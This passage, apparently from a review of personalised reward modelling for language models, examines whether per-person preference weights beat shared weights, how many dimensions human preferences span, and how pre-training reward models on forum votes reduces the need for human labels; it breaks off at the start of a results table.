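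Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second mistake, which affected the baseline. The released code loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of the existing reward model's final scoring layer.

### Separating common from personal preferences

Correcting the data still leaves the question of whether personal weights help. A method like LoRe can beat an existing reward model because it has learned what people in the dataset generally like, because it has learned how they differ, or both. Its weights combine the two. Eldagla and colleagues therefore developed a variant called Reward Basis Decomposition, which writes each person's weights as a sum:

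person's weights = common weights + personal deviation

Anna's weights on length, accuracy and warmth were (−0.5, 2, 0.5), and Ben's were (−1, 0.5, 0.5). Their common weights are the average, (−0.75, 1.25, 0.5). Anna's deviation from that average is (0.25, 0.75, 0), and Ben's is the opposite. In the earlier example, answer 1 was longer, more accurate and colder than answer 2, by one unit each. With the common weights, the gap in scores is −0.75 + 1.25 − 0.5 = 0, so they can't predict which answer either person will choose. With the deviations added, the model gives Anna a 73% chance of choosing answer 1 and Ben a 27% chance. Personal deviations should improve predictions if real people differ as Anna and Ben do.

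The method fits the features, common weights and deviations together. It penalizes the size of the common weights and the deviations separately, and unlike LoRe, it allows negative weights. After training, the researchers can set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy changes on held-out labels.

On the Community Alignment sample, the full model scored about 67%, 3.0 percentage points above the existing reward model. LoRe, on the same corrected data, scored about 61%, 3.2 points below the existing reward model. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training labels correctly, having largely memorised them. The new variant predicted only 72.5% of its training labels but did better on new pairs.

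The entire gain came from the common weights. The personal deviations made a difference of −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across training runs and numbers of features. Eldagla and colleagues checked two possible explanations for this null result:

- The penalty might have kept the deviations too small to matter. Removing it completely still gave a difference of only −0.12 ± 0.24 points.
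- People might have supplied too few labels. But the 141 people with at least 200 labels showed no gain from personal weights, and neither did the 37 with at least 250.

In another comparison, the researchers scored each person's held-out pairs with weights fitted to that person and with weights fitted to another person chosen at random. The difference in accuracy was about zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

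### Adapting to people outside the training data

Sharing features is supposed to save the most labels when a new person has provided only a few. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 people from the Community Alignment sample, froze the features and common weights, and fitted only a personal deviation for each of 60 new people. The table shows held-out accuracy for the new people, with standard deviations over three runs.

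| Labels from each new person | Existing reward model | Common weights only | With personal deviation | Effect of personal deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The common weights improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for people whose labels the model had never seen. Adding five labels from the new person reduced accuracy by 1.24 points. With only three runs, none of the four decreases is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign of a gain at any number of labels.

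Under the theory, few-shot adaptation could fail even if people do differ, because fitting the weights adds error. With the eight features on which the researchers tuned their method, this k/n error is 1.6 times the noise variance for five labels and 0.16 times for 50. Fitting the weights is worthwhile only if people's tastes vary by more than this. A penalty on the deviations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The result is therefore consistent with real but modest differences between people that can't be estimated reliably from 50 noisy choices.

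In this experiment, the best number of labels to collect from a new person was zero. The main fit of the common part used roughly 27,000 training labels from 200 people, but everyone who arrives later can benefit from it. The saving in labels comes from pooling, which needs neither task weights nor a search for several shared features.

### Planted preferences as a check

To check that their method could detect personal differences at all, Eldagla and colleagues planted some of their own.

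The researchers first created 60 artificial people who liked and disliked various combinations of ten traits, such as confidence and formatting. All of them judged answers from the same pool, and in 37% of distinct pairs at least two people preferred different answers. Weights fitted to a person predicted that person's choices better than weights fitted to someone else, by an average of 40 percentage points over four runs. The method can therefore find personal preferences when they are strong and the labels are free of noise. But the artificial people averaged 240 labels each, and the researchers left out pairs about which a person would have been nearly indifferent. Even with these advantages, the method matched only about half of the people to their own planted preferences rather than someone else's.

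The second check was closer to the real data because it used embeddings of real PRISM answers. The researchers chose one direction in the embeddings, removed the existing preference along it, and gave two groups of participants opposite preferences along it. With 15 labels per person, accuracy rose from 54% without these planted preferences to 83% with them. Accuracy was 88% with personal weights and 57% with a single set of weights for everyone, so having few labels per person doesn't by itself prevent the method from working.

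However, the planted signal was very strong, at half the length of a typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each component would be 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as an ordinary component. A signal eight times stronger gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that even the weaker one was well above what the method needs. The researchers reported no results for strengths between zero and this level, so the check can't show how faint a preference the method can detect. It also used only two groups with exactly opposite tastes, which is simpler than one would expect from real people.

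Eldagla and colleagues accept that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings represent differently. All their experiments use embeddings from one reward model, which its developers trained to give the same score for everyone. Such training could blur features on which people disagree, but it evidently didn't erase them all, because the method recovered planted preferences for several traits from the same kind of embedding.

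### What the common part captures

The common weights depend very little on whose labels the researchers used. They divided 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and trained a separate model on each. On labels from the second half, the model trained on the first half scored 67.0%, and the model trained on the second half scored 67.2%. A developer could apparently replace all the source people in this dataset with others with almost no drop in score.

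Replacing the dataset lowered the score much more. On Community Alignment, the common part learned from PRISM scored 59.8%, below the existing reward model's 63.6%, while the common part learned from Community Alignment itself scored 70.5%. "What people generally like" in one dataset can therefore be a poor guide to another, even though both contain judgements from a wide range of people. The two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their participants, so this experiment can't show which difference matters.

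The researchers also tried to identify what the common part rewards. It leaned slightly towards answers that were more confident, helpful, fluent, diverse and well formatted. Length didn't explain the results, since choosing the answer with more words was right only 50.8% of the time. These descriptions are tentative because the researchers used a language model to write contrasting examples of each trait, and the direction they got from the examples depended on which model wrote them. For repetition, examples from two models gave partly opposite directions.

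Personal weights may still help during training. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single linear score directly to everyone's labels, it reached 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. The common part of their full model, which also includes personal weights, reached 63.3% and 70.5%. Both are single scores for everyone, so the difference must come from how the researchers trained them. The personal weights may absorb some noise and leave a cleaner common part, but a better choice of penalty is a simpler explanation. A pooled model in another study reached 64.2% on new PRISM participants without any personal weights.

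### Later comparisons on the same data

Two studies from 2026 include new runs of LoRe on Reddit TLDR and PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (January) proposes meta reward modeling, which learns good starting weights for new people. Lee and colleagues (April) use a range of plausible weights for each person instead of a single estimate. The table shows accuracy on new people's labels. The Reddit TLDR results use 150 labels per source worker.

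| Dataset | Study | Pooled model | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | (LoRe) |
| PRISM | *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Reddit TLDR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | (LoRe) |
| Reddit TLDR | *One Adapts to Any* | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Reddit TLDR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |

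In both new runs, LoRe loses its large advantage on PRISM and does slightly worse than the pooled model. The formatting error probably didn't affect these comparisons, since it would have allowed accuracies far above the 60s. On Reddit TLDR, LoRe's advantage shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6.

Lee and colleagues also repeated LoRe's test on simulated users from PersonalLLM. In the most diverse setting, where LoRe's published gain was about seven points, LoRe scored 88.6% on new users and the pooled model scored 90.5%. This isn't an exact replication, because they trained a small language model along with the features instead of using frozen embeddings. The result still suggests that LoRe's success depends on details of training even when the assumption of shared features is true.

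A personalisation method can also look good simply because researchers compared it with a poorly trained pooled model. In *One Adapts to Any*, a pooled model trained on 100 labels per source worker scored 67.8% on Reddit TLDR, which is higher than LoRe's published score with 150 labels per source worker and another 50 from each new person.

The two newer methods beat the pooled model by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points. *One Adapts to Any* also reports a slightly higher 65.2% for its own method on PRISM, but that version uses embeddings from a newer reward model, so the 64.9% in the table is the fairer comparison.

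These small gains might reflect personal preferences, but they could also come from better training of the shared part. The January study tested its method without several of its components, but it did not test the starting weights alone on new people, which would have been equivalent to setting the personal deviations to zero. In the April study, replacing the training objective with the standard one cut accuracy on new PRISM participants from 61.6% to 58.1%, which is below the pooled model. This drop of 3.5 percentage points is more than twice the full method's advantage over the pooled model.

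Lee and colleagues varied the number of labels from each new PRISM participant between one and nine. Their method's advantage over PAL, the best competitor, was largest with one label. A single choice gives very little information about a person, so most of that advantage probably comes from what the method learned about people in general. On Reddit TLDR, source workers supplied 150 labels each and new workers 50, but the January method was no more accurate for the source workers (69.0%) than for the new ones (69.5%). Three times as many labels should have helped if personal preferences were important and hard to estimate.

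Lee and colleagues' method improved the predicted probabilities more than the predicted choices. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. This could help developers judge how far to trust a reward model's score. It isn't clear evidence of personalisation, since making the pooled model less confident might achieve much of the same improvement.

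Average accuracy could hide a minority whose preferences the shared features miss. The January study checked for this by reporting accuracy for the new PRISM participants whom each method served worst. Its own method scored only 37.9% for the lowest tenth, which is worse than guessing. But this group was selected for its low scores, and some low scores would occur by chance. If everyone had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 test pairs, the lowest tenth would still average about 43%. The result is therefore consistent with a badly served minority but doesn't establish that one exists.

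SynthesizeMe, one of the competing methods in the January study, describes a person in words instead of numbers. It uses a language model to turn the person's past choices into a written profile, which then guides the model's judgements. It scored 64.5% on new PRISM participants, again close to the pooled model's 64.2%.

### Answers written to fit one person's criteria

If tastes on PRISM and Reddit TLDR differ only slightly, those datasets are poorly suited to measuring the benefits of personalisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the better answer always depends on what the person asking wants. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different person, on arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, the researchers had a written list of what that person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote one answer to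 satisfy the list and another to avoid satisfying it.

Human annotators confirmed that the answers differed as intended. On a five-point scale for how well an answer met the person's criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The labels came from this procedure, not from the people who asked the questions, so the benchmark is closer to a planted-preference test than to PRISM.

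General reward models did better on it than most of the models designed for personalisation. Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, scored between 66.6% and 71.9% on the three subjects. VPL scored between 58.3% and 67.3%, and PAL did about as well as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.9%. Ma and colleagues did not test LoRe.

This comparison provides little evidence about the value of personal labels. With one question per person, there were no earlier choices from which to estimate that person's weights. The researchers trained the personalised models on data from a public chatbot arena and had to adapt them to the benchmark. By default, they also withheld each person's history from the models.

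The general models' scores show that personal preferences overlap with widely shared ones. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers. A model that had no information about the person could therefore often pick the preferred answer. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation.

Adding a person's earlier questions directly to the input made the general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn these questions into a list of likely criteria recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the scores without any history. The separate model learned from thousands of other people's questions and criteria, so it also transfers knowledge from source tasks to a new person, but through written criteria instead of a few numerical weights.

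Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores select better personalised answers, which held-out accuracy alone can't show. Six reward models selected from answers written by a small language model, and a larger model judged the selected answers against each person's criteria. The reward models' ranking by answer quality had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking on the benchmark, and 0.09 with their ranking on a set of comparisons derived from PRISM. With six models, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so neither test reliably identifies which reward model will select the answers that people want.

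## How many dimensions human preferences take up

Sharing features saves labels only if k, the number of shared features, is small. At ten labels per unknown, as in the earlier regression example, a new person would need to give 60 labels if k is 6 and 1,000 if k is 100. Published figures range from 1 to about 100, largely because researchers have counted different things. The lowest figures come from data on people's choices, in which dimensions with small effects are hard to detect.

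### Reading the number off a table

Suppose four people judge the same four pairs of answers. The first answer in each pair is one unit more accurate than the second. The first answer is also one unit warmer in pairs 1 and 2, and one unit colder in pairs 3 and 4. Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2. Fay and Gus like warmth (a weight of +1), while Hana and Ivan dislike it (−1). The table shows how much higher each person scores the first answer than the second.

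| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gus | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hana | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ivan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into two patterns. One has a 2 in every cell and represents the shared taste for accuracy. The other has +1 or −1 in every cell and represents the disagreement about warmth. Each pattern's strength, called its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared cells, which is 8 for the first and 4 for the second. Any further singular values are zero, so k is 2.

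In the theorems, k is the number of directions needed to write down everybody's weights. If all four people liked warmth equally, the rows would be identical and k would be 1, even though people would still care about two qualities. So k can be very small even when people have many reasons for liking an answer, provided they weigh those reasons in the same way.

Effective rank summarises the singular values in one number. It is e raised to the power of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their total. Here the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an effective rank of 1.89. Two equally strong patterns would give 2, and a single pattern would give 1. The intrinsic rank that Du and colleagues use is similar, at 1.8 for this table.

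Real tables contain choices instead of scores, which makes the second pattern harder to see. All four people score the first answer higher in every pair, so if they always chose the answer they scored higher, their choices would be identical. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose the first answer 95% of the time when its score is 3 points higher and 73% of the time when it is 1 point higher, and detecting that difference takes many labels.

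Noise also adds patterns. If 100 people chose between 100 pairs by tossing coins, with choices recorded as +1 and −1, the largest singular value would be about 20 and the rest would decline gradually. A real pattern that explained a quarter of the variation would have a singular value of 50 and stand out. One that explained half a percent would have a singular value of 7 and be indistinguishable from the noise. Researchers therefore plot the singular values in order and look for an elbow, the point where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. Effective rank is less useful for noisy tables because it counts the noise too, and it would be about 80 for the coin tosses.

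### Results from tables of choices

When Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on their PRISM data with 40 labels from each new user, its predictions improved as they added shared functions, but the gains shrank beyond six. The singular values levelled off at about the same point. The researchers suggest that developers could use this elbow to choose the number of shared functions, k, without training a model for every candidate value.

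Six is the best direct estimate from a table of this kind, but it may reflect GPT-4o's role-play rather than people's tastes, because GPT-4o wrote all the labels. The estimate also depends on the budget of 40 labels. With more labels per user, a seventh or eighth function might be worth having.

The number of dimensions looks even smaller for real people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to Community Alignment with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 features, and its advantage over the existing reward model was about the same each time. This fits their finding that personal weights added nothing on that dataset.

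Such a result can understate the true number of dimensions, because a few strong directions can predict most choices even when people also differ in smaller ways. The researchers built their artificial people's tastes from ten concepts, but a single feature with positive and negative weights predicted 89% of choices, and using more than four features did not improve accuracy.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimated how strongly each feature of an answer affected each person's choices in Community Alignment, then calculated the spread of each feature's effect across people. The spread was largest for paragraphs versus bullet points, at 0.42, and the next largest was 0.22. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

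Adjusting only this feature to each person improved predictions slightly. With 16 conversations from a person, AUC rose by about 1.1%, a statistically significant gain. This suggests that real people differ along at least one dimension. The difference may have been detectable here because the method estimated one weight at a time and started from the population average.

### Counting the reasons behind choices

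Larger numbers come from studies that list what people like without testing whether people differ. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on pairs of answers. They told GPT-4o which answer the visitor had preferred and asked it to infer the reasons. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which they merged into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons, including clarity, thoroughness and humour.

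These 21 categories appear to cover more than 89% of the dataset. The abstract describes this figure as the share of "preference variation across individuals" that they capture, but the analysis can't measure that because it doesn't compare individuals. The paper also describes the figure as a share of the 4,469 distinct reasons, but the category sizes it lists add up to 2,752, or 62%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to choose from a list of reasons why an answer had won. They picked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. This supports the categories as explanations, but the participants were explaining other people's votes, and the options included GPT-4o's suggestion.

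Movva and colleagues found features automatically by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few items from a longer list, on the difference between two answers' embeddings. The list had 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active for a typical pair of answers. Across seven datasets, these features achieved an average of 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

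Features that predict choices in one dataset can have the opposite effect in another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win in the Reddit and arena data, but less likely in Anthropic's early RLHF data. If each dataset is a task, a shared feature needs a weight that can be positive for one task and negative for another. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the seven datasets do not share one set of 32 features.

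### Principal components of answers

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a collection of embeddings varies most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, 2025) applied it to about 550,000 preference labels, some from people and some from GPT models. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They treated each principal direction of these differences as a separate reward function, and used a few labels from a new task to weight the functions.

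In this study, the tasks were attributes such as humour or scientific rigour. With five labels per attribute and a small reward model supplying the embeddings, the method reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for a single score trained on the original data. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 directions. With only three labels per attribute, fewer directions sometimes worked better.

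The figure of 100 is weak evidence of how many ways people differ, because the principal directions hardly depend on anyone's preferences. If a person had chosen the other answer, the difference between the embeddings would change sign, but its contribution to the average of xxᵀ would stay the same. The labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. Without that subtraction, random labels would give the same directions. Luo and colleagues also tried 100 random directions, which scored 84.8% with the same five labels, so most of the improvement on this model came from fitting weights to the new task. On a larger reward model, the principal directions had a clearer advantage, scoring 93.1% compared with 87.5% for the better set of random directions.

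The directions in which answers vary are also a poor guide to what people care about. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model propose reasons for choosing between options and condense them into named dimensions. For answers from language models, 15 such dimensions captured 6% of the variation in the embeddings, while the best possible 15 directions would have captured roughly 40%.

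People may ignore most of that variation. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments with about 450 people on moral dilemmas and another 450 on films. They used ten named dimensions, which captured about 14% to 17% of the variation. Models guided by these dimensions predicted people's choices better than models restricted to random directions. This supports the idea that a few dimensions can be enough, though the choices were not between chatbot answers.

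### Reward models built on named attributes

Some developers choose the features themselves. An influential example is ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Its designers froze an eight-billion-parameter reward model and trained a linear layer to predict ratings for named attributes. A second, small network weights each attribute based on the prompt. ArmoRM has 19 attributes, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting reward models.

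This design is close to a shared representation with task weights, except that the weights vary with the prompt instead of the person. The number 19 is a design choice, not a measurement. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) similarly used 20 features for each of two sets of simulated users, although the users in one set were created by combining just three contrasts: simple or expert, brief or detailed, and friendly or impersonal.

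Named attributes often overlap, so their number overstates the number of dimensions. Luo and colleagues compared different attributes' weights on the 100 directions. Storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity. When two attributes correlate that strongly, a single direction captures about 93% of their combined variation. Scientific rigour had a correlation of −0.46 with general chat quality, and many other pairs were nearly unrelated.

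A test with spoken answers supports the same conclusion. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), human votes on five named qualities predicted which answer people preferred overall. A model with a separate weight for each quality was right 92.1% of the time, no better than one that weighted all five equally. The raters' overall impressions may have influenced their votes on each quality, which would make the qualities look more alike than they are.

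Eldagla and colleagues used effective rank to measure this kind of overlap among the embedding directions for eleven concepts, such as confidence, safety and creativity. They derived the directions from a language model's contrasting examples. The effective rank was only 3.48 for all eleven directions and 1.54 for five concepts related to quality.

The effective rank of 3.48 describes how one reward model's embeddings represent a list of concepts that the researchers chose. When they removed most of the quality concepts and added six stylistic ones, the effective rank rose to 5.19. No person's choices went into the calculation, so 3.48 is not the number of dimensions in people's tastes.

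### Small weight updates are a different claim

Fine-tuning a language model can also take very few dimensions. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with more than 100 million weights, by adjusting only 200 numbers. A fixed random matrix converted these numbers into changes to all the weights. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this achieved 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. They called the fewest adjustable numbers needed to reach this level the task's intrinsic dimension.

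Intrinsic dimension measures how many numbers training has to adjust for one task, whereas k measures how many numbers distinguish one task from another. Fitting each of 1,000 people well with a separate 200-number update would not show that their tastes have anything in common. Even if the same 200 random directions worked for everybody, training would have to fit 200 numbers for each new person instead of eight.

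A single preference can also involve a large update. Vodrahalli and colleagues used rank-128 corrections to the weights to train language models to be more concise, which made answers about 60% shorter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a correction of that rank contains about a million numbers, although a user's taste for concise answers could be represented by a single task weight. They used rank 128 for every preference and didn't look for the smallest rank that would work.

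### What a measured k can miss

**Sparse labels hide small dimensions.** The PRISM table that Shenfeld and colleagues used has about 1,500 people and 2,262 pairs, but only 3% of its cells contain a label. If the blanks count as zeros, a standard result about random matrices implies that the decomposition can detect a pattern only if it explains at least about 1.6% of the variation in the complete table. With every cell filled, 0.05% would be enough. Suppose one person in ten has a concern that arises in one pair in ten. The concern affects 1% of the cells, so the decomposition would miss it even if the concern decided all those choices. PReF's later training steps also use the text of the answers and might recover some of what the decomposition misses, but the elbow comes from the decomposition alone.

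**A frozen embedding limits which preferences can be measured.** In the embeddings that Eldagla and colleagues used, the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. A linear score on those embeddings can hardly reward one without the other, so people who want only one would look much like people who want both. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. On the remaining questions, their embeddings still contained only about four fifths of the signal that a fully trained reward model captured.

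The answers people compare also limit how many dimensions can be measured. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model refuses to answer. Community Alignment's answers, which one model wrote with instructions to express diverse values, differ more in content. Two datasets could therefore give different values of k for the same people.

**Rare but important concerns may lie outside the leading dimensions.** Vodrahalli and colleagues' 1% cut-off removed 209 of their 230 categories, and none of the remaining 21 is safety. Luo and colleagues found that the weights for safety were spread fairly evenly over their 100 directions, while those for ordinary chat were concentrated in the first few. On safety questions, random directions did about two percentage points better than the principal ones with both of their reward models, a difference within the margin of error. The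 principal directions did better with a general language model. These results show no consistent sign that the principal directions capture safety especially well.

Choosing k by average accuracy has the same weakness. If a concern matters in 1% of pairs and the model would otherwise guess on them, a feature that predicts those pairs perfectly raises accuracy by only half a percentage point, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

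An experiment by Movva and colleagues shows that average accuracy can reveal little about safety. Voters in the arena data strongly disliked refusals and often chose an unsafe answer instead. A reward model trained on their votes picked the right answer to safety questions only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reversing the 1,000 labels most affected by this preference raised the score to 46.2%, while accuracy on everything else stayed within the margin of error.

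## Reward models pre-trained on preferences from many sources

A developer can train a whole reward model on millions of cheap preferences, such as forum votes, and then continue training it on a small set of human labels. This is a simpler way to share what is learned across tasks than fitting features and task weights. In this line of work, a task is a dataset or a topic rather than a person.

Pre-training can greatly reduce the need for human labels when they are scarce. In one test, a reward model pre-trained on 15 million votes and then trained on 7,000 labels did better on average than one trained on 100,000 labels without pre-training, although the two sets contained different kinds of labels. With 800,000 labels, the benefit nearly disappeared for the largest model. Pre-training on more votes also did not improve predictions on tests of subjective preferences, where human labels are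 hardest to replace.

### Preference model pre-training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed this extra stage of training, which they call preference model pre-training. It comes after ordinary pre-training on text and before training on human labels. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, built the comparisons from public data:

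- StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question. The better answer is the one with more upvotes, with a bonus if the person who asked had accepted it.
- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differ only in the last comment. Again, upvotes decide which is better.
- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs of page sections, before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. The restored version counts as better.

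The researchers then trained the models on seven target tasks, with and without the extra stage. One target was human comparisons of summaries, another was choosing the right ending for a short text, and the other five were sets of moral judgements. Most of the targets therefore weren't preference labels in the usual sense.

With 500 target pairs, pre-training on all three sources clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. For the largest model (52 billion parameters), the benefit was clearest with fewer than about 10,000 pairs.

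The sources helped even when they had little in common with the target, and models pre-trained on two of them seem to have learned much the same things. Askell and colleagues combined two models of summary preferences, one pre-trained on Reddit and the other on StackExchange, and accuracy rose by only about 0.5%.

### When a source ranks answers differently

Pre-training can also make a reward model worse. Askell and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which a model had to learn an arbitrary ranking of 676 two-letter symbols. They pre-trained models on versions of the ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random pairs of symbols swapped, then trained them on the correct ranking. The more pairs were swapped, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct ranking. Beyond a certain number of swaps, the pre-trained models did worse than a model with no pre-training.

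The researchers suspected that the same thing happens with real data, because a model that has learned what StackExchange voters like may have to unlearn part of it. To make pre-training less specific, they turned each pair into two easier comparisons. The better answer should score higher with the word "good" in front of it than with "bad", and the worse answer should score higher with "bad". A model trained this way learns roughly which answers are good, but not a detailed ranking. On average, accuracy on the target tasks was 5% higher than with ordinary pre-training pairs after training on 500 target pairs, and 2% higher after 5,000.

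A second problem was that models could learn superficial cues. When Askell and colleagues pre-trained a model on comparisons alone, it did better than one with no pre-training when there were few target labels, but eventually fell behind as labels were added. They think such models rely on features like length and word frequency. They solved the problem by also training the model to reproduce the better text in each pair.

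### Which forum to learn from

Wang, Lin and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, used the same idea on a larger scale in *WorldPM* (2025). They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three forums to find out which forum's votes were most useful.

The table shows percent accuracy on five tests, where guessing would score about 50. "Arena" uses the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, and "Objective" uses pairs in which only one answer is correct. The other three are benchmarks that cover several kinds of question. The table includes ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named attributes, for comparison.

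| Test | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Objective | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

The model trained on StackExchange did better on every test than the models trained on other forums. It also predicted the choices of Arena visitors better than ArmoRM did, although the StackExchange votes were on answers that people had written for other people.

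Most surprisingly, votes on mathematical answers alone were about as useful for judging general chat as votes from the whole network. Wang and colleagues got similar results from programming questions alone, and from the other 170 or so sites together. Across these subsets, the largest difference on any test was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.2 between forums.

So the community that voted mattered much more than the topic. This fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that changing the dataset mattered far more than changing the people within one. If a developer treats topics as tasks, labels on one topic may be enough for many others. But the result also suggests that what voters value barely differs between these topics, so separate task weights may have little to capture.

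The StackExchange sites have similar rules and moderation, which could explain part of the agreement. Another possible explanation is that the underlying language model can already recognise a good answer, and votes on almost any topic are enough to elicit this ability. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two explanations.

### What more votes improved

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. On twelve test sets, they tracked the Bradley-Terry loss, which penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to the preferred answer.

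The loss fell steadily for all three models on tests with deliberately misleading answers, such as well-written answers that contain a factual error or don't address the question. On questions with a correct answer, only the largest model improved throughout. The smallest didn't improve on any of these tests, and the middle one improved on two but got worse on some of the harder ones.

The models improved partly because they relied less on length. StackExchange voters tend to prefer longer answers, and the models learned this quickly. Early in training, they picked the preferred answer about 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly constant while the second kept rising, which suggests that models need many votes to learn when a shorter answer is better.

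### Subjective preferences did not improve

The results were different on tests of what people or AI judges prefer when there is no correct answer. Wang and colleagues used three such tests, based on choices by Arena visitors, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgements by GPT-4. On all three, the loss soon stopped falling as the number of votes increased, and on some it rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

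Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that their models gave less weight to length and formatting as training continued, while the people and AI judges in the tests still tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers. A model could therefore get better at judging content and still lose points for choosing the shorter answer.

To test this, the researchers added length and three kinds of formatting to the prediction, each with its own weight. Every model's predictions then account for the judges' taste in style, so any remaining difference between models should come from content. With this correction, the largest model beat the middle one on the Arena choices, but still not on GPT-4's judgements.

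They also had the reward models choose the best of 256 answers to each question. An AI judge then compared the chosen answers with another model's. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training votes. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only for the best answer from a human perspective, the largest reward model did best after 0.6 million. More training votes therefore helped or hurt depending on the judge's instructions.

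Style explains only part of the result, though. Even after the correction for style, more votes did not improve the subjective scores, and Wang and colleagues do not determine why. The trained annotators' ratings are the clearest problem for the explanation, because correcting for style hardly affected them and the loss still did not fall.

Noise in the labels is another possible cause, since nobody can predict random choices, but the models had not reached the limit that noise sets on accuracy. After 800,000 votes, the seven-billion-parameter model predicted 62.8% of Arena choices, and later training on other labels raised the best score for a model of that size to 66.8%, after correcting for style. Those other labels seem to have contained some information about Arena visitors' preferences that the votes lacked.

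This is a serious limitation because developers most need human labels for subjective qualities. Wang and colleagues expect progress on subjective preferences to come more from better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences than from additional pre-training data.

### Gains with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 labels

Wang and colleagues then trained the pre-trained models on labels in the ordinary way. They used three datasets of very different sizes: HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a collection from the RLHFlow project. For each dataset, they trained one reward model starting from the model pre-trained on votes and another starting from the plain language model.

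They report 18 accuracy scores for each reward model, corrected for style. The table gives the simple averages, in percent.

| Labels | 7B, no pre-training | 7B, pre-trained | 72B, no pre-training | 72B, pre-trained |
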